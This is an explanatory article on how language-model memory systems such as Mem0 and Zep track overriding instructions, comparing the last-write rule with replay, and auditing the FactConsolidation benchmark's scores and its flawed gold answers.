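# Testing whether language model memory systems follow updated rules and overrides

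## What it means for a later instruction to override an earlier one

A memory system is software that stores past conversations, or notes on them, and later supplies part of that material to a language model. Assistants use one to remember that a user doesn't eat meat, or keeps work appointments in a separate calendar. An override is a later statement that changes what an earlier instruction or fact requires, by replacing, narrowing, suspending or cancelling it. The rule in force is what the user's instructions require when the model is asked a question, given every override so far.

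Researchers test memory systems by giving them a history in which later statements override earlier ones, then asking a question or setting a task that depends on those changes. They compare the reply with a gold answer, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. A stale answer is a reply that follows a superseded statement, meaning one that a later statement has overridden. Most of these tests date from 2025 and 2026.

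### Why assistants have memory systems

A language model produces each reply from the text in its context window, which contains the conversation so far and any instructions and documents the surrounding software has added. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares the window to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the model's training data. When a new conversation starts, the window holds only what the software puts there. Memory therefore depends on saving information and reading it back. Anthropic describes one instance of its Claude models writing the information down and a later instance reading it.

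Context windows, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words), have grown a lot. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

This weakens one of the original arguments for memory systems. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) argued, when GPT-4o took 128,000 tokens, that months of conversation would outgrow any context window. That is still true of some agents, which accumulate logs of their own work as well as conversation, but many users' histories would now fit. The paper's other argument has held up better. It pointed out that a remark about diet may sit among hours of discussion about programming, and that models use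 distant text less reliably.

Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *MEME*, had the model gpt-4.1-mini answer questions about histories of roughly 35,000 tokens each. Answering cost 16 cents per history with the whole history in the context window, and four cents or less with five of the six memory systems tested. For one of those five, reading the history beforehand cost another 55 cents.

Long conversations can be condensed even without a separate memory system. When a Claude chat nears the limit of its context window, Anthropic's software has the model summarize the earlier messages to make room. The full history stays available for reference, but the window now holds a summary of those messages, which may leave out details such as an exception to a rule.

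### From a conversation to an answer

A statement passes through four stages on its way to an answer. During ingestion, the system reads a conversation and writes to its store. During maintenance, it may merge stored items, mark them as outdated, delete them or leave them alone. When a question arrives, retrieval selects stored items, commonly the top-k (the k highest-ranked ones). The answering model then reads those items along with the question and writes the reply.

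Papers divide the memory process into slightly different stages. Jung and colleagues use encoding, maintenance and retrieval. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) splits the writing stage into summarization and storage, and *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) lists representation, storage, retrieval and maintenance. These differences are mostly in how the steps are grouped and named. A more useful distinction, also from Jung and colleagues, is between the answering model and the internal model, which is the language model a memory system uses to extract and file information. The two can be the same model or very different ones, so a score for "Mem0" or "Graphiti" means little unless we know which model filled each role.

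An instruction can be lost or mishandled at any of these stages. In one rule from Garg and colleagues' test, a man named Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. If ingestion shortens this to "Sylas draws elaborate maps", no later stage can recover the condition. During maintenance, a system may keep "Dan likes pizza" after Dan has come to hate it. Many later statements on a topic don't override earlier ones, so a system may also make the opposite mistake and reject "Dan likes burgers" as contradicting "Dan likes pizza", although both can be true. Retrieval can return items that resemble the question but aren't relevant to it.

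Researchers disagree somewhat about the last stage. Garg and colleagues do not count it as a failure of the memory system when the answering model has the right items but reasons badly. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) focus on nearly the same situation. They use "state drift" for cases in which the current fact is in the window but the agent acts on a stale or incomplete version of it. The second view seems more useful for overrides, because a system that returns an instruction and three amendments without showing how they fit together leaves the hardest part of the task to the answering model, and users who get a stale answer will not care which component caused it.

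### The main families of memory system

The simplest arrangement is to use no memory system and put the entire history into the model's context window. Researchers call this full context and use it as a comparison condition. Because the model receives the whole history, every error comes from reading or reasoning.

Raw retrieval stores the original text in chunks and searches them when a question comes. One standard search method, BM25, ranks chunks by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for chunk length. It can miss chunks that use a different form of a word. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that the question "what meetings did I attend?" failed to match memories containing "attending a meeting" until the company normalized verb forms. The other standard method uses embeddings. A model turns each chunk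 into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and the search returns the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. Neither method accounts for whether a statement still holds. An old instruction and its replacement tend to cover the same subject in similar words, so they rank close together, and either may come first.

A third family extracts facts. In the original version of Mem0, which Chhikara and colleagues describe, a language model reads the newest pair of messages, together with a running summary and the ten messages before them, and pulls out candidate facts. For each candidate the system looks up the ten most similar facts already in the store. The model then chooses one of four operations:

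- ADD creates a new memory when the store has no equivalent.
- UPDATE augments an existing memory with complementary information.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new information contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the store as it is.

Until April 2026, Mem0's software treated a new fact as overriding any stored fact it contradicted, and removed the old one. The company abandoned this approach because overwriting had sometimes erased key information and deletion had sometimes removed facts that would matter later. The new version only adds facts. When a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay in the store, and according to Mem0's migration guide, retrieval is now supposed to rank the current fact higher. The decision about which fact is valid has therefore moved from ingestion to retrieval and, where both facts come back, to the answering model. Results for "Mem0" from before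 and after the change concern two quite different designs.

Zep, a commercial memory service, and Graphiti, the open-source engine beneath it, store facts in a graph. The nodes are people, places and things, and each fact is an edge between two nodes. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes four timestamps on every edge. Two record when the fact began and ceased to be true in the world, and two record when the system created the edge and when it marked it as invalid. A language model compares each new edge with related edges. If it finds a contradiction and the edges' periods of validity overlap, the system sets the end date of the old edge to the start date of the new one. The old edge stays in the graph as history. Zep's documentation page *Facts* gives the example of Kendra, who loves Adidas shoes until a pair breaks and then states a preference for Puma. Zep attempts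 to invalidate the Adidas edge and adds two new ones, for the broken shoes and for Puma.

Dates let such a system handle facts that arrive out of order. In an example on Zep's blog, the software learns of a 2024 divorce before it learns of the 2005 wedding. It orders the two events by when they happened, so the marriage edge expires even though it arrived later. However, the dates depend on how a language model reads the text. Zep's release note *More accurate fact validity dates* says that soft deadlines no longer cause the software to mark a fact as invalid, which implies that they used to.

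The last family lets a language model keep its own notes in a folder of text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents commands for viewing, creating, editing, renaming and deleting files. In its example of an edit, the model replaces the line "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green", which leaves no trace of blue in the file. The format would also allow a line such as "green since May, before that blue", so how much of the override the file records depends on what the model writes. Jung and colleagues tested two systems of this kind, a plain one that keeps everything in a single file and a wiki in which a model compiles daily logs into articles by topic.

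### Kinds of override

The simplest override is a replacement. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send the invoices to Maria," and later says, "Send the invoices to Tom." The new instruction covers everything the old one did, so the old one is now useful only as history.

A scoped exception holds only under a stated condition or for a stated time. If invoices go to Maria and the user later adds, "Anything over 5,000 euros goes to Tom," both instructions are in force and Maria still receives the rest. A system that treats the second instruction as a replacement will send Tom the small invoices too.

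"Don't send any invoices in August" is a temporary suspension. It is strictly a scoped exception that covers a period of time, but it deserves its own name because it ends without a new instruction. On 1 September the instruction about Maria applies again.

Cancellation withdraws a statement without replacing it, and its effect depends on which statement it withdraws. If the user cancels the original instruction ("forget what I said about the invoices"), no rule remains. If the user cancels a suspension of that instruction ("August is fine after all"), the original instruction applies again. The wording can be almost identical in the two cases. A system that cancels by deleting whatever looks most relevant may handle the first case correctly but, in the second, delete the instruction it should restore.

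Finally, a rule can change through a dependency rule, a statement that makes one value depend on another. The user says, "If Maria goes on leave, Tom takes the invoices", and mentions some weeks later that Maria's leave has begun. The second remark contains no instruction and no mention of invoices, yet it changes who should get them. Jung and colleagues define the correct answer in such cases with a small formula. Let *p* be the value that changes, *p\** its new value, and *v* the value that depends on it. Then

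$$v^* = \begin{cases} \phi_v(p^*) & \text{if the user has stated a rule } \phi_v \\ \bot & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

where ⊥ means that no answer follows. In one of their rules, a change of health condition to high blood pressure switches the user's medication to an invented drug called Thrynexol. Had the user never stated that rule, the right reply to a question about the medication after the change would be that it is uncertain. The old value is wrong in both cases. The definition also applies to its own results: if a third value depends on *v*, it changes in turn. Each step from a statement to another that depends on it is a hop, a question that needs two or more hops is a multi-hop question, and the statements that one must combine to reach the answer form a rule chain.

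### The last-write rule and replay

The easiest way to find the rule in force is to take the newest statement about an item as the valid one. This is the last-write rule, and databases have long used versions of it. It gives the correct answer for replacements. If a user has named four different recipients for the invoices over the years, most recently Tom, the invoices should go to Tom.

The alternative is to replay the statements. One starts with no rules, takes the statements in order, and treats each as an operation on whatever the earlier ones have left. Only then does one ask the question. For statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$, with $R_i$ standing for the set of rules after the *i*-th,

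$$R_0 = \varnothing, \qquad R_i = \mathrm{apply}(s_i, R_{i-1}), \qquad \text{answer} = \mathrm{eval}(R_n, \text{date}, \text{circumstances}).$$

Unlike the last-write rule, replay can handle statements that act on other statements, such as cancellations, and answers that depend on the date and circumstances of the question as well as on the text.

The two policies give different results once a suspension ends. Suppose a user says in June, "Send me the sales report every Monday", and in July, "No sales reports in August." Under the last-write rule, the assistant sends no report on the first Monday of September, because the July statement is the newest one about sales reports. Under replay, the assistant sends the report, because the July statement blocks the June one only for dates in August. No message arrives between July and September that could prompt the system to revise its store.

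Any decent model will probably recognize that August is over if it has both statements in front of it, but a memory system can apply the last-write rule long before the answering model is involved. If Mem0 in its original form had treated the July statement as a contradiction and chosen DELETE, the Monday rule would have been lost in July. By September, the answering model could see that the ban had expired but could not tell from the store which rule to return to. A graph with dates does better, though perhaps not well enough. If the internal model classes the two statements as contradictory, the procedure that Rasmussen and colleagues describe closes the Monday edge at the start of August. If the August edge ends with the month, the graph holds no open edge about reports in September. Both facts are still there with their dates, and the answering model might reconstruct the rule from them,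 but it would have to disregard the end date on the Monday edge.

Fan and colleagues use this contrast to build tests. They write each scenario as a program of typed operations (rules, updates, scoped exceptions, commitments, retractions) and compute the gold answer by replaying it. They also run several lazy policies, including one that follows the most recent mention, and count a scenario as a trap when at least one of these policies gives an answer different from the gold answer. Other scenarios test for the opposite error, which is discarding an earlier decision that still stands.

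Replay requires knowing what kind of operation each statement is, but people do not label their remarks as suspensions or exceptions. "No sales reports in August" could come from a user who is going on holiday, or from one who has lost patience with the reports and will cancel them for good in September. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by writing the program first and then having a language model turn it into dialogue, whereas a deployed memory system has to infer the operations from the dialogue.

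### Two older research problems

Both halves of this problem have precedents in dialogue state tracking, which goes back at least to 2013 in the form that Fan and colleagues discuss. In this task, software kept a record of what a user wanted over the course of a conversation. The record typically consisted of slots and values fixed in advance for one domain, such as a price range for a restaurant search, and researchers scored the record itself. Fan and colleagues point out that the newer tests of memory systems differ in two ways. They leave the form of the record open and score only the resulting behaviour. They also deliberately revise facts and decisions across many sessions, whereas the older datasets mostly had a cooperative user adding to a goal within a single dialogue.

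The other precursor is knowledge editing, which tries to change a single fact inside a trained model without retraining it. Researchers in that field use the term "ripple effects" for the changes that should follow in other facts when one fact changes. Jung and colleagues compare these effects to dependency rules. In their setting, the fact is stored outside the model, where anyone can inspect it, but the facts that depend on it must still change.

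### A worked example

The following example is constructed. In the first months of a year, a user gives an assistant four statements, in this order and on different days:

1. "For work trips book trains, not flights."
2. "If the client is abroad, flights are fine."
3. "No flights in March, the budget is frozen."
4. "The freeze is lifted."

All four come before 28 March. May the assistant book a flight to a foreign client on 28 March?

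Replaying the statements gives the following.

| After statement | What the statement does | Work flights allowed | Foreign client, 28 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets the basic rule | Never | No |
| 2 | Adds a scoped exception | If the client is abroad | Yes |
| 3 | Suspends flights for March | If the client is abroad and the date is not in March | No |
| 4 | Cancels statement 3 | If the client is abroad | Yes |

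The answer is yes. Statement 4 removes the suspension, so statements 1 and 2 apply as they did before it. The client is abroad, so the exception in statement 2 applies despite the preference for trains.

Statement 4 cancels statement 3, so two ambiguities in statement 3 do not affect the answer. The wording does not specify whether flying in March or booking in March is forbidden, and it is debatable whether the rule was meant to cover foreign clients.

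The last-write rule fails here because the newest statement that mentions flights is statement 3, which gives an outdated no. If the rule is applied to the budget instead, the newest statement is statement 4, but that sentence by itself permits nothing. It mentions neither flights nor trains, so a reader who has only that sentence cannot tell what was frozen. Its only link to the rest of the chain is the word "freeze", which refers back to "frozen" in statement 3. A question such as "Can I fly to the client in Oslo on the 28th?" has no distinctive word in common with statement 4, and a system that retrieves only some of the four statements may arrive at either answer.

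Someone can also answer yes to this question for the wrong reason, by taking "the freeze is lifted" to mean that all flights are now allowed. That reading would give the wrong answer for a client in the user's own country on 28 March. The correct answer under the four statements is then no, because lifting the freeze restores the earlier rules, and the first of those still calls for trains.

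## Tests built from numbered lists of contradicting facts

The simplest test of overrides uses a numbered list of facts instead of a conversation. Later facts contradict earlier ones, and the tester states that the higher number takes precedence, then asks questions about the facts. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) built a test of this kind, called FactConsolidation, in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, and many later papers on memory systems have reused it. FactConsolidation is part of MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark of 2,071 questions that also covers retrieval, learning from labelled examples and understanding long texts.

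### How the test works

The facts come from MQuAKE, a 2023 dataset for knowledge editing that supplies pairs of sentences, one true and one rewritten to be false. Hu and colleagues gave the true sentence in each pair a lower number than the false one, then joined many pairs into a list. In the shortest list, statement 158 is "The capital of India is New Delhi" and statement 341 is "The capital of India is Grosseto" (Grosseto is a town in Tuscany). A model that follows the list should answer Grosseto.

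The four lists hold 455, 2,310, 4,580 and 18,332 statements. Papers call them 6K, 32K, 64K and 262K, after their approximate length in tokens. Each list has 100 single-hop and 100 multi-hop questions, 800 in all. A single-hop question needs one statement, as in "Which country was tool A created in?" A multi-hop question needs several, as in "What is the location of death of the spouse of person B?", where the model has to find the spouse first.

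Each item on the lists is something like "the capital of India", and many items have no conflicting statements. *MoM* (2026), which tests a memory system on three of the lists, reports that later statements overwrite 131 of the 239 distinct items in the 6K list and 5,321 of the 8,445 in the 262K list.

The system under test receives the list in chunks, each in a user message asking it to memorize the chunk. The question then comes with an explanation that each fact has a serial number and that "the newer fact has larger serial number". The model is instructed to "solve the conflicts of facts in the knowledge pool by finding the newest ..." and to answer only from the list "rather than the real facts in real world". The scoring program ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles, and counts a reply as correct if it contains the gold answer. Hu and colleagues limited replies to ten tokens,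 which leaves little room for a model to name several candidates.

Every override in these lists replaces an earlier fact, and none narrows, suspends or cancels one. The instruction amounts to the last-write rule, so a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model can handle cases where that rule fails, such as the ban on sales reports that lapses at the end of August. The multi-hop questions require a model to combine statements, but these are ordinary facts about people and places, and none is a dependency rule.

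### Scores in the two versions of the paper

Hu and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in July 2025 and the conference version in June 2026. Later papers quote both, which causes some confusion. Hu and colleagues renamed the ability under test from "conflict resolution" to "selective forgetting" in the conference version. The main results in both versions cover only the 262K list. All the retrieval and memory systems in the table below used GPT-4o-mini as the answering model.

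| System, 262K list | July 2025: single-hop / multi-hop (%) | June 2026: single-hop / multi-hop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, full context | – | 78 / 28 |
| GPT-4o, full context | 60 / 5 | 60 / 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full context | 45 / 5 | 45 / 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, full context | 36 / 5 | 36 / 5 |
| BM25 | 56 / 3 | 48 / 3 |
| NV-Embed-v2 (embedding search) | 55 / 6 | – |
| HippoRAG-v2 (graph-based search) | 54 / 5 | 54 / 5 |
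| Contriever (embedding search) | 18 / 7 | 18 / 7 |
| MemoRAG (search guided by a small model) | – | 21 / 7 |
| Mem0 | 18 / 2 | 18 / 2 |
| Zep | – | 7 / 3 |

No retrieval or memory system scores above 7% on multi-hop questions in either version. In the first version, 7% is also the highest multi-hop score overall. In the conference version, GPT-5-mini, a newer model that read the whole list without a memory system, scores 28%.

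On single-hop questions, Mem0 and Zep did much worse than plain BM25, and worse than GPT-4o-mini without a memory system. Two features of the set-up may have hurt them. To save money, Hu and colleagues gave Mem0, Zep and a few other systems chunks of 4,096 tokens, while the simpler methods got chunks of 512. The answers also depend on the serial numbers, which a system that extracts facts can easily drop when it stores "the capital of India is Grosseto".

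Some of the models labeled "full context" received only part of the list. The test software drops the oldest chunks when a list exceeds the context window, so GPT-4o received less than half the statements in the 262K list. Truncation can't explain all of the difficulty, because GPT-4.1-mini had room for every statement and scored only 36% on single-hop questions.

Because the scores were low, Hu and colleagues tested whether the task was solvable by running o4-mini, a reasoning model, on the two shorter lists. On the 6K list, it correctly answered all the single-hop questions and 80% of the multi-hop ones, but on the 32K list its scores fell to 61% and 14%. They concluded that the task is sound and that the systems lack long-range reasoning.

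Hu and colleagues also tried rewording the instruction for GPT-4.1-mini. When a blunter version told the model always to overwrite the earlier fact, its single-hop score changed from 36% to 40% and its multi-hop score from 5% to 4%. When a cautious version allowed overwriting only if the later fact explicitly negated the earlier one, the scores were 28% and 4%. They infer that prompting alone cannot solve the problem and that memory systems need dedicated mechanisms. This is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, because they tested the rewording on only one model, and with 100 questions per score, a four-point change could easily be chance.

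### Results from 2026

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 800 questions with full context and the original instruction. They also ran their own approximate version of the benchmark's BM25 agent, with GPT-4o-mini answering from the top ten chunks. They had decided in advance to use the first model on their candidate list whose projected cost fit their budget, which ruled out GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both listed ahead of the Gemini models. The scores are newer than those of Hu and colleagues, but the best models of December 2026 might score much higher.

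| Single-hop / multi-hop (%) | 6K | 32K | 64K | 262K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Hu and colleagues) | 92 / 28 | 88 / 10 | 85 / 13 | 60 / 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 / 90 | 98 / 70 | 98 / 71 | 65 / 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 83 | 96 / 61 | 95 / 56 | 77 / 25 |
| BM25 with GPT-4o-mini | 70 / 19 | 65 / 7 | 60 / 4 | 56 / 4 |

With the original instruction, the Gemini models had almost no trouble choosing the newer of two contradicting facts at lengths up to 64K tokens. GPT-4.1-mini's failure to improve with better wording therefore has more to do with that model than with prompting. Both Gemini models' scores still fell steeply at 262K tokens, where the cheaper model did better.

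The BM25 agent, using GPT-4o-mini, answered only 19 of 100 multi-hop questions correctly on the 6K list, even though its ten chunks covered about 83% of the list. Over all 800 questions, by Pakhomov and Nijkamp's count, the ten chunks contained every statement needed for a correct lookup in 496 cases, and the agent got 262 of those right.

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight memory systems on the 262K list and reports one score for the single-hop and multi-hop questions together. The best system was also the simplest, a baseline called RAW-RAG. It splits the original text into windows of 256 tokens, uses embeddings to find the 128 closest to the question, and has a second model pick the best 15. It scored 46% with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and 54% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Mem0 came second with 40% and 35%, and MemOS last with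 12% and 11.5%. If the two question sets count equally, as they do in the original benchmark, RAW-RAG's 54% means it got at least eight multi-hop questions right, because perfect single-hop answers would give only 50%.

Bao and colleagues then added common memory operations to RAW-RAG, one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini. The score fell from 46% to 21% when they extracted short facts, to 27% when they added summaries and to 26.5% when they expanded the search through a graph. Leaving the text alone seems safest for this kind of list, which makes sense because each statement is already a short, self-contained fact marked with its place in the order.

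Mem0's 40% is hard to reconcile with the two scores Hu and colleagues report for it, which average 10%. Both papers used the same benchmark, list and answering model, so the gap presumably comes from chunk size, retrieval settings, the prompt or the version of Mem0's software. The gap is larger than most differences between systems within either paper, so rankings that combine scores from separate papers are almost worthless here.

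Two other papers suggest why multi-hop questions are so much harder. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports results for six systems on the 6K and 32K lists, using a substring match over the top ten items. All six scored 100% on single-hop questions, but on multi-hop questions they scored 28 to 37% on the 6K list and 17 to 19% on the 32K list. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), a language model picks out the groups of statements that a question depends on, and a fixed rule then keeps the highest-numbered statement in each group. GPT-4o-mini picked exactly the right group for 99 of 100 single-hop questions on the 6K list. It found both groups needed for only 34 of 100 multi-hop questions, mostly because it merged different relations into one group.

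One multi-hop question names Rogério Ceni, a Brazilian goalkeeper, and asks for the capital of the country where his sport began. The answer depends on a statement about the capital of India. The question doesn't mention India, so a search based on its wording is unlikely to rank that statement above those about other capitals. A system has to find the sport and then the country before it can search for the capital. This is much harder than deciding which of two statements about the capital is newer.

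### A program that applies the last-write rule

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also measured how well the benchmark's stated rule performs by itself. They wrote a program that uses no language model and learns nothing from data. It works as follows.

1. It compares each statement with 35 fixed sentence patterns, such as "The capital of … is …", and turns a match into a subject, a relation and a value. Statement 158 becomes India, capital, New Delhi.
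2. For each combination of subject and relation, it keeps the statement with the highest number and discards the rest. Statement 341 replaces statement 158, so the capital of India is now Grosseto.
3. It joins the surviving facts into a graph, in which each fact is an edge from its subject to its value.
4. It looks for names from the graph in the wording of the question. In the example above it finds "Rogério Ceni".
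5. It follows every path of one to six edges from that name, scores each path by how well its relations fit the words of the question, and answers with the value at the end of the best one. If nothing fits, it abstains, which counts as wrong.

The score of a path in step 5 is a hand-made formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\min(\ell, 60)}{100} + \sum_{r} w_r + 12\,t - 0.55\,e - 0.45\,u + 0.35\,c - 6\,q$$

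Here $\ell$ is the length in characters of the name found in the question, and $w_r$ is the weight, from 1 to 5, of the strongest phrase in the question that points to relation $r$ on the path. The flag $t$ is 1 if the question has a form associated with the path's last relation, and 0 otherwise. The path has $e$ edges, $u$ relations that no phrase in the question points to, and $c$ distinct relations that some phrase points to. The flag $q$ is 1 if the answer already occurs in the question, which usually means the path is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

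The formula is crude and specific to this dataset, but it requires no understanding of the facts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp developed the program on the 6K list and froze it before running it on the other three. Across all four lists, it answered 642 of the 800 questions correctly (80.25%), scoring 94.0% on single-hop and 66.5% on multi-hop questions. Without the 6K list, it scored 74.5% overall. On the 262K list, it scored 88% on single-hop and 36% on multi-hop questions, better than any system in either version of the paper by Hu and colleagues.

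The comparison is a little unfair to the memory systems, because the program was written for known sentence patterns and reads the whole list at once, while a memory system has to handle any text and takes it in piece by piece. But the program was built to test what the questions require, and it shows that most of them require bookkeeping that a few hundred lines of ordinary code can do.

As a check, Pakhomov and Nijkamp reversed the rule and kept the lowest-numbered statement each time. The program then lost 526 of its 642 correct answers, including all 266 of its correct multi-hop answers, so the overrides matter for most of the questions. But 115 of the single-hop questions that the program solved involve no conflict, because the list gives only one value for each fact involved.

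### Gold answers that the rule cannot reach

The program answers the question about the goalkeeper Rogério Ceni with Grosseto. It goes from Ceni to his sport, from the sport to India, and from India to the newest statement about its capital, as the instruction requires. The benchmark marks this answer wrong because its gold answer is New Delhi, which statement 341 had overwritten.

The likely cause is the way Hu and colleagues combined the source material. An edit written for one MQuAKE question can contradict a fact that another question depends on. For example, one question may depend on India's real capital, while an edit for another moves the capital to Grosseto. This causes no problem if the two are kept separate, but in a single list the later statement overrides the earlier one for both questions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that MQuAKE's maintainers warn of such conflicts in one subset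 when researchers apply many edits together, although Hu and colleagues don't name the subset they used.

The program failed on 158 questions. In 67 of them, no path of up to six edges through the surviving facts leads to the gold answer, but restoring the overwritten statements creates one. This could happen by chance, since restoring old statements opens many new paths, but it happened only about a quarter of the time for gold answers borrowed from other questions in the same set. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, also checked the 67 questions separately and agreed that every gold answer depends on an overwritten statement. In 50 cases the gold answer itself had been overwritten, and in the other 17 only an earlier link in the chain had.

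In 78 of the remaining failures, the program could have reached the gold answer. Its authors expect that it chose the wrong path in most of these. Another 13 failures depend on a sentence form that the program cannot parse.

| List | Program, single-hop (%) | Program, multi-hop (%) | Unreachable gold answers, single-hop | Unreachable gold answers, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6K | 100 | 95 | 0 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
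| 32K | 95 | 62 | 2 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| 64K | 93 | 73 | 2 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| 262K | 88 | 36 | 3 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

These counts set a rough upper limit on the multi-hop scores. A model that followed the rule perfectly should score about 96% on the 6K list but only about 66% on the 262K list, which Hu and colleagues use for their main results. Measured against 66% rather than 100%, GPT-5-mini's 28% looks somewhat better, but the memory systems' 2% to 7% still looks bad.

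The language models do much worse on these 67 questions than on those the program solves.

| Questions | Number | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | BM25 agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that the program solves | 642 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 41.6 |
| All with unreachable gold answers | 67 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 6.0 |
| Multi-hop, program solves | 266 | 74.4 | 66.2 | 11.7 |
| Multi-hop, unreachable | 60 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 0 |
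| Multi-hop at 262K, program solves | 36 | 11 | 36 | 11 |
| Multi-hop at 262K, unreachable | 34 | 3 | 12 | 0 |

The top two rows exaggerate the effect. Of the 67 questions, 60 are multi-hop, and 34 of those come from the longest list, so they would be hard with any gold answer. The Gemini models still show a large gap on multi-hop questions alone. At 262K, the gap nearly disappears for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 4 of 36 right in one group and 1 of 34 in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash still shows a difference (13 of 36 against 4 of 34), though on few questions.

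On the 67 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the program's answer, which is the one the rule requires, 17 times. It gave the official gold answer seven times and some other answer 43 times. So the benchmark penalized it for following the rule in about a quarter of these cases, but in most of them it didn't follow the chain correctly under either reading. The 17 answers that followed the rule include all four of the affected questions on the short 6K list.

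Leaving out the 67 questions would raise the overall scores modestly, from 75.0% to 80.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 35.6% to 38.3% for the BM25 agent. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 200 errors, 98 are on questions that the program solves, including 61 on the 262K list. The bad gold answers make scores on the hardest parts of the benchmark difficult to interpret, but they don't fully explain the failure on long lists.

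The audit's main limitation for this subject is that it tested no system with a learned or structured store, so it doesn't show how Mem0 or Zep would do on the two groups of questions. It also covers only four lists, and questions about the same list share facts and therefore errors. Allowing for that widens the margin around the program's 80.25% to between 67% and 93%. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran each Gemini model only once, and nobody has independently checked how accurately their program parses the statements. Their BM25 agent retrieved the same ten chunks as the closest variant of the official code for only 134 of the 800 questions, though the agent's scores on the 262K list (56% and 4%) are close to the published ones.

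### Facts that contradict what the model knows

The newer statement in each pair is false, and a language model usually knows the true one from training. In an example from *CMI-Mem* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the list states that Theodor Herzl speaks French. When asked which language he speaks, Qwen3.7-Max may recognize the planted statement as false and answer "German", even though the memory system correctly returned the planted statement. Wang and colleagues left out the multi-hop questions for this reason. They argue that the test penalizes models more heavily the more they know.

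*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) treats world knowledge as less of a concern, because the facts are synthetic and the evaluation isn't meant to test world knowledge. But world knowledge can still determine the model's replies even though it doesn't determine the gold answers, and this is what worries Wang and colleagues.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98% or 99% of single-hop questions correctly on the three shorter lists, although it surely learned in training that Grosseto isn't the capital of India. A good model will evidently answer from false statements when they are in its context and it is explicitly instructed to ignore the real world. The answering prompt that Wang and colleagues print, in abridged form, includes an instruction to prefer the most recent memory but no warning about real-world facts. That difference could explain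 why they saw the problem and why it had so little effect on Gemini's scores.

The answering model doesn't account for all the variation in the paper's results. With Qwen3.7-Max answering every time, single-hop scores ranged from 15% for simple retrieval of five passages to 66% for the larger version of the paper's own memory system, so differences between the memory systems must be producing that spread.

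World knowledge may still have affected the older scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single-hop score hardly changes with the length of the list (46% at 32K, 45% at 64K and 43% at 262K), while GPT-4o's drops from 88% to 60%. If length isn't what limits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a preference for true facts could be, but checking this would require the model's wrong answers, which the published scores don't include.

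Counterfactual facts cause a more basic problem. The superseded statement is normally the true one, so a model that answers "New Delhi" may have followed statement 158, or it may have retrieved nothing and answered from its training. A user's private instructions don't have this ambiguity, because training doesn't teach a model whether Maria or Tom should get the invoices. Training also doesn't bias the model towards the old instruction, as it does towards the old fact. In this respect the test is probably harder than ordinary use, although its uniform sentences and explicit numbering make it easier in others.

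Wang and colleagues raise a separate objection to the scoring. A reply that quotes both the old and the new value gets full marks because the gold answer occurs somewhere in it, so they used a language model as the judge instead. The problem matters for systems that write long replies, but hardly affects the original results, where replies were limited to ten tokens, or the Gemini models, whose visible replies averaged about two words.

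### What a low score shows

Hu and colleagues read low scores as a failure of "selective forgetting", which they describe as detecting and discarding outdated information. But the questions don't test whether a system discards anything, since one that keeps every statement and reads the numbers correctly would score the same as one that deletes the old statements. A system that discarded exactly the outdated statements could still fail the multi-hop questions because it never found the second link.

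Hu and colleagues faced a related doubt in peer review, where one reviewer called the task "boutique" and "somewhat fabricated". The area chair recommended a weak acceptance but remained unsure whether the task would generalize beyond synthetic serial numbers. Hu and colleagues replied that a natural history of more than 100,000 tokens with clear labels for what to forget would be very hard to build, and that an artificial one isolates the ability to forget. This is a fair defence of using artificial data, but it is weaker support for the claim that the data isolate forgetting, because retrieval, composition, length and faulty gold answers all affect the multi-hop scores.

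The single-hop scores are easier to interpret. When a model can see the whole text of a short list, a low score suggests that it has trouble preferring a newer statement to an older one, or to its own knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash had almost no such trouble by this measure. If a memory system has a low single-hop score but the same answering model does well with full context, the system probably lost or failed to retrieve something. The score doesn't show whether that was the statement itself, its number or its place in the order.

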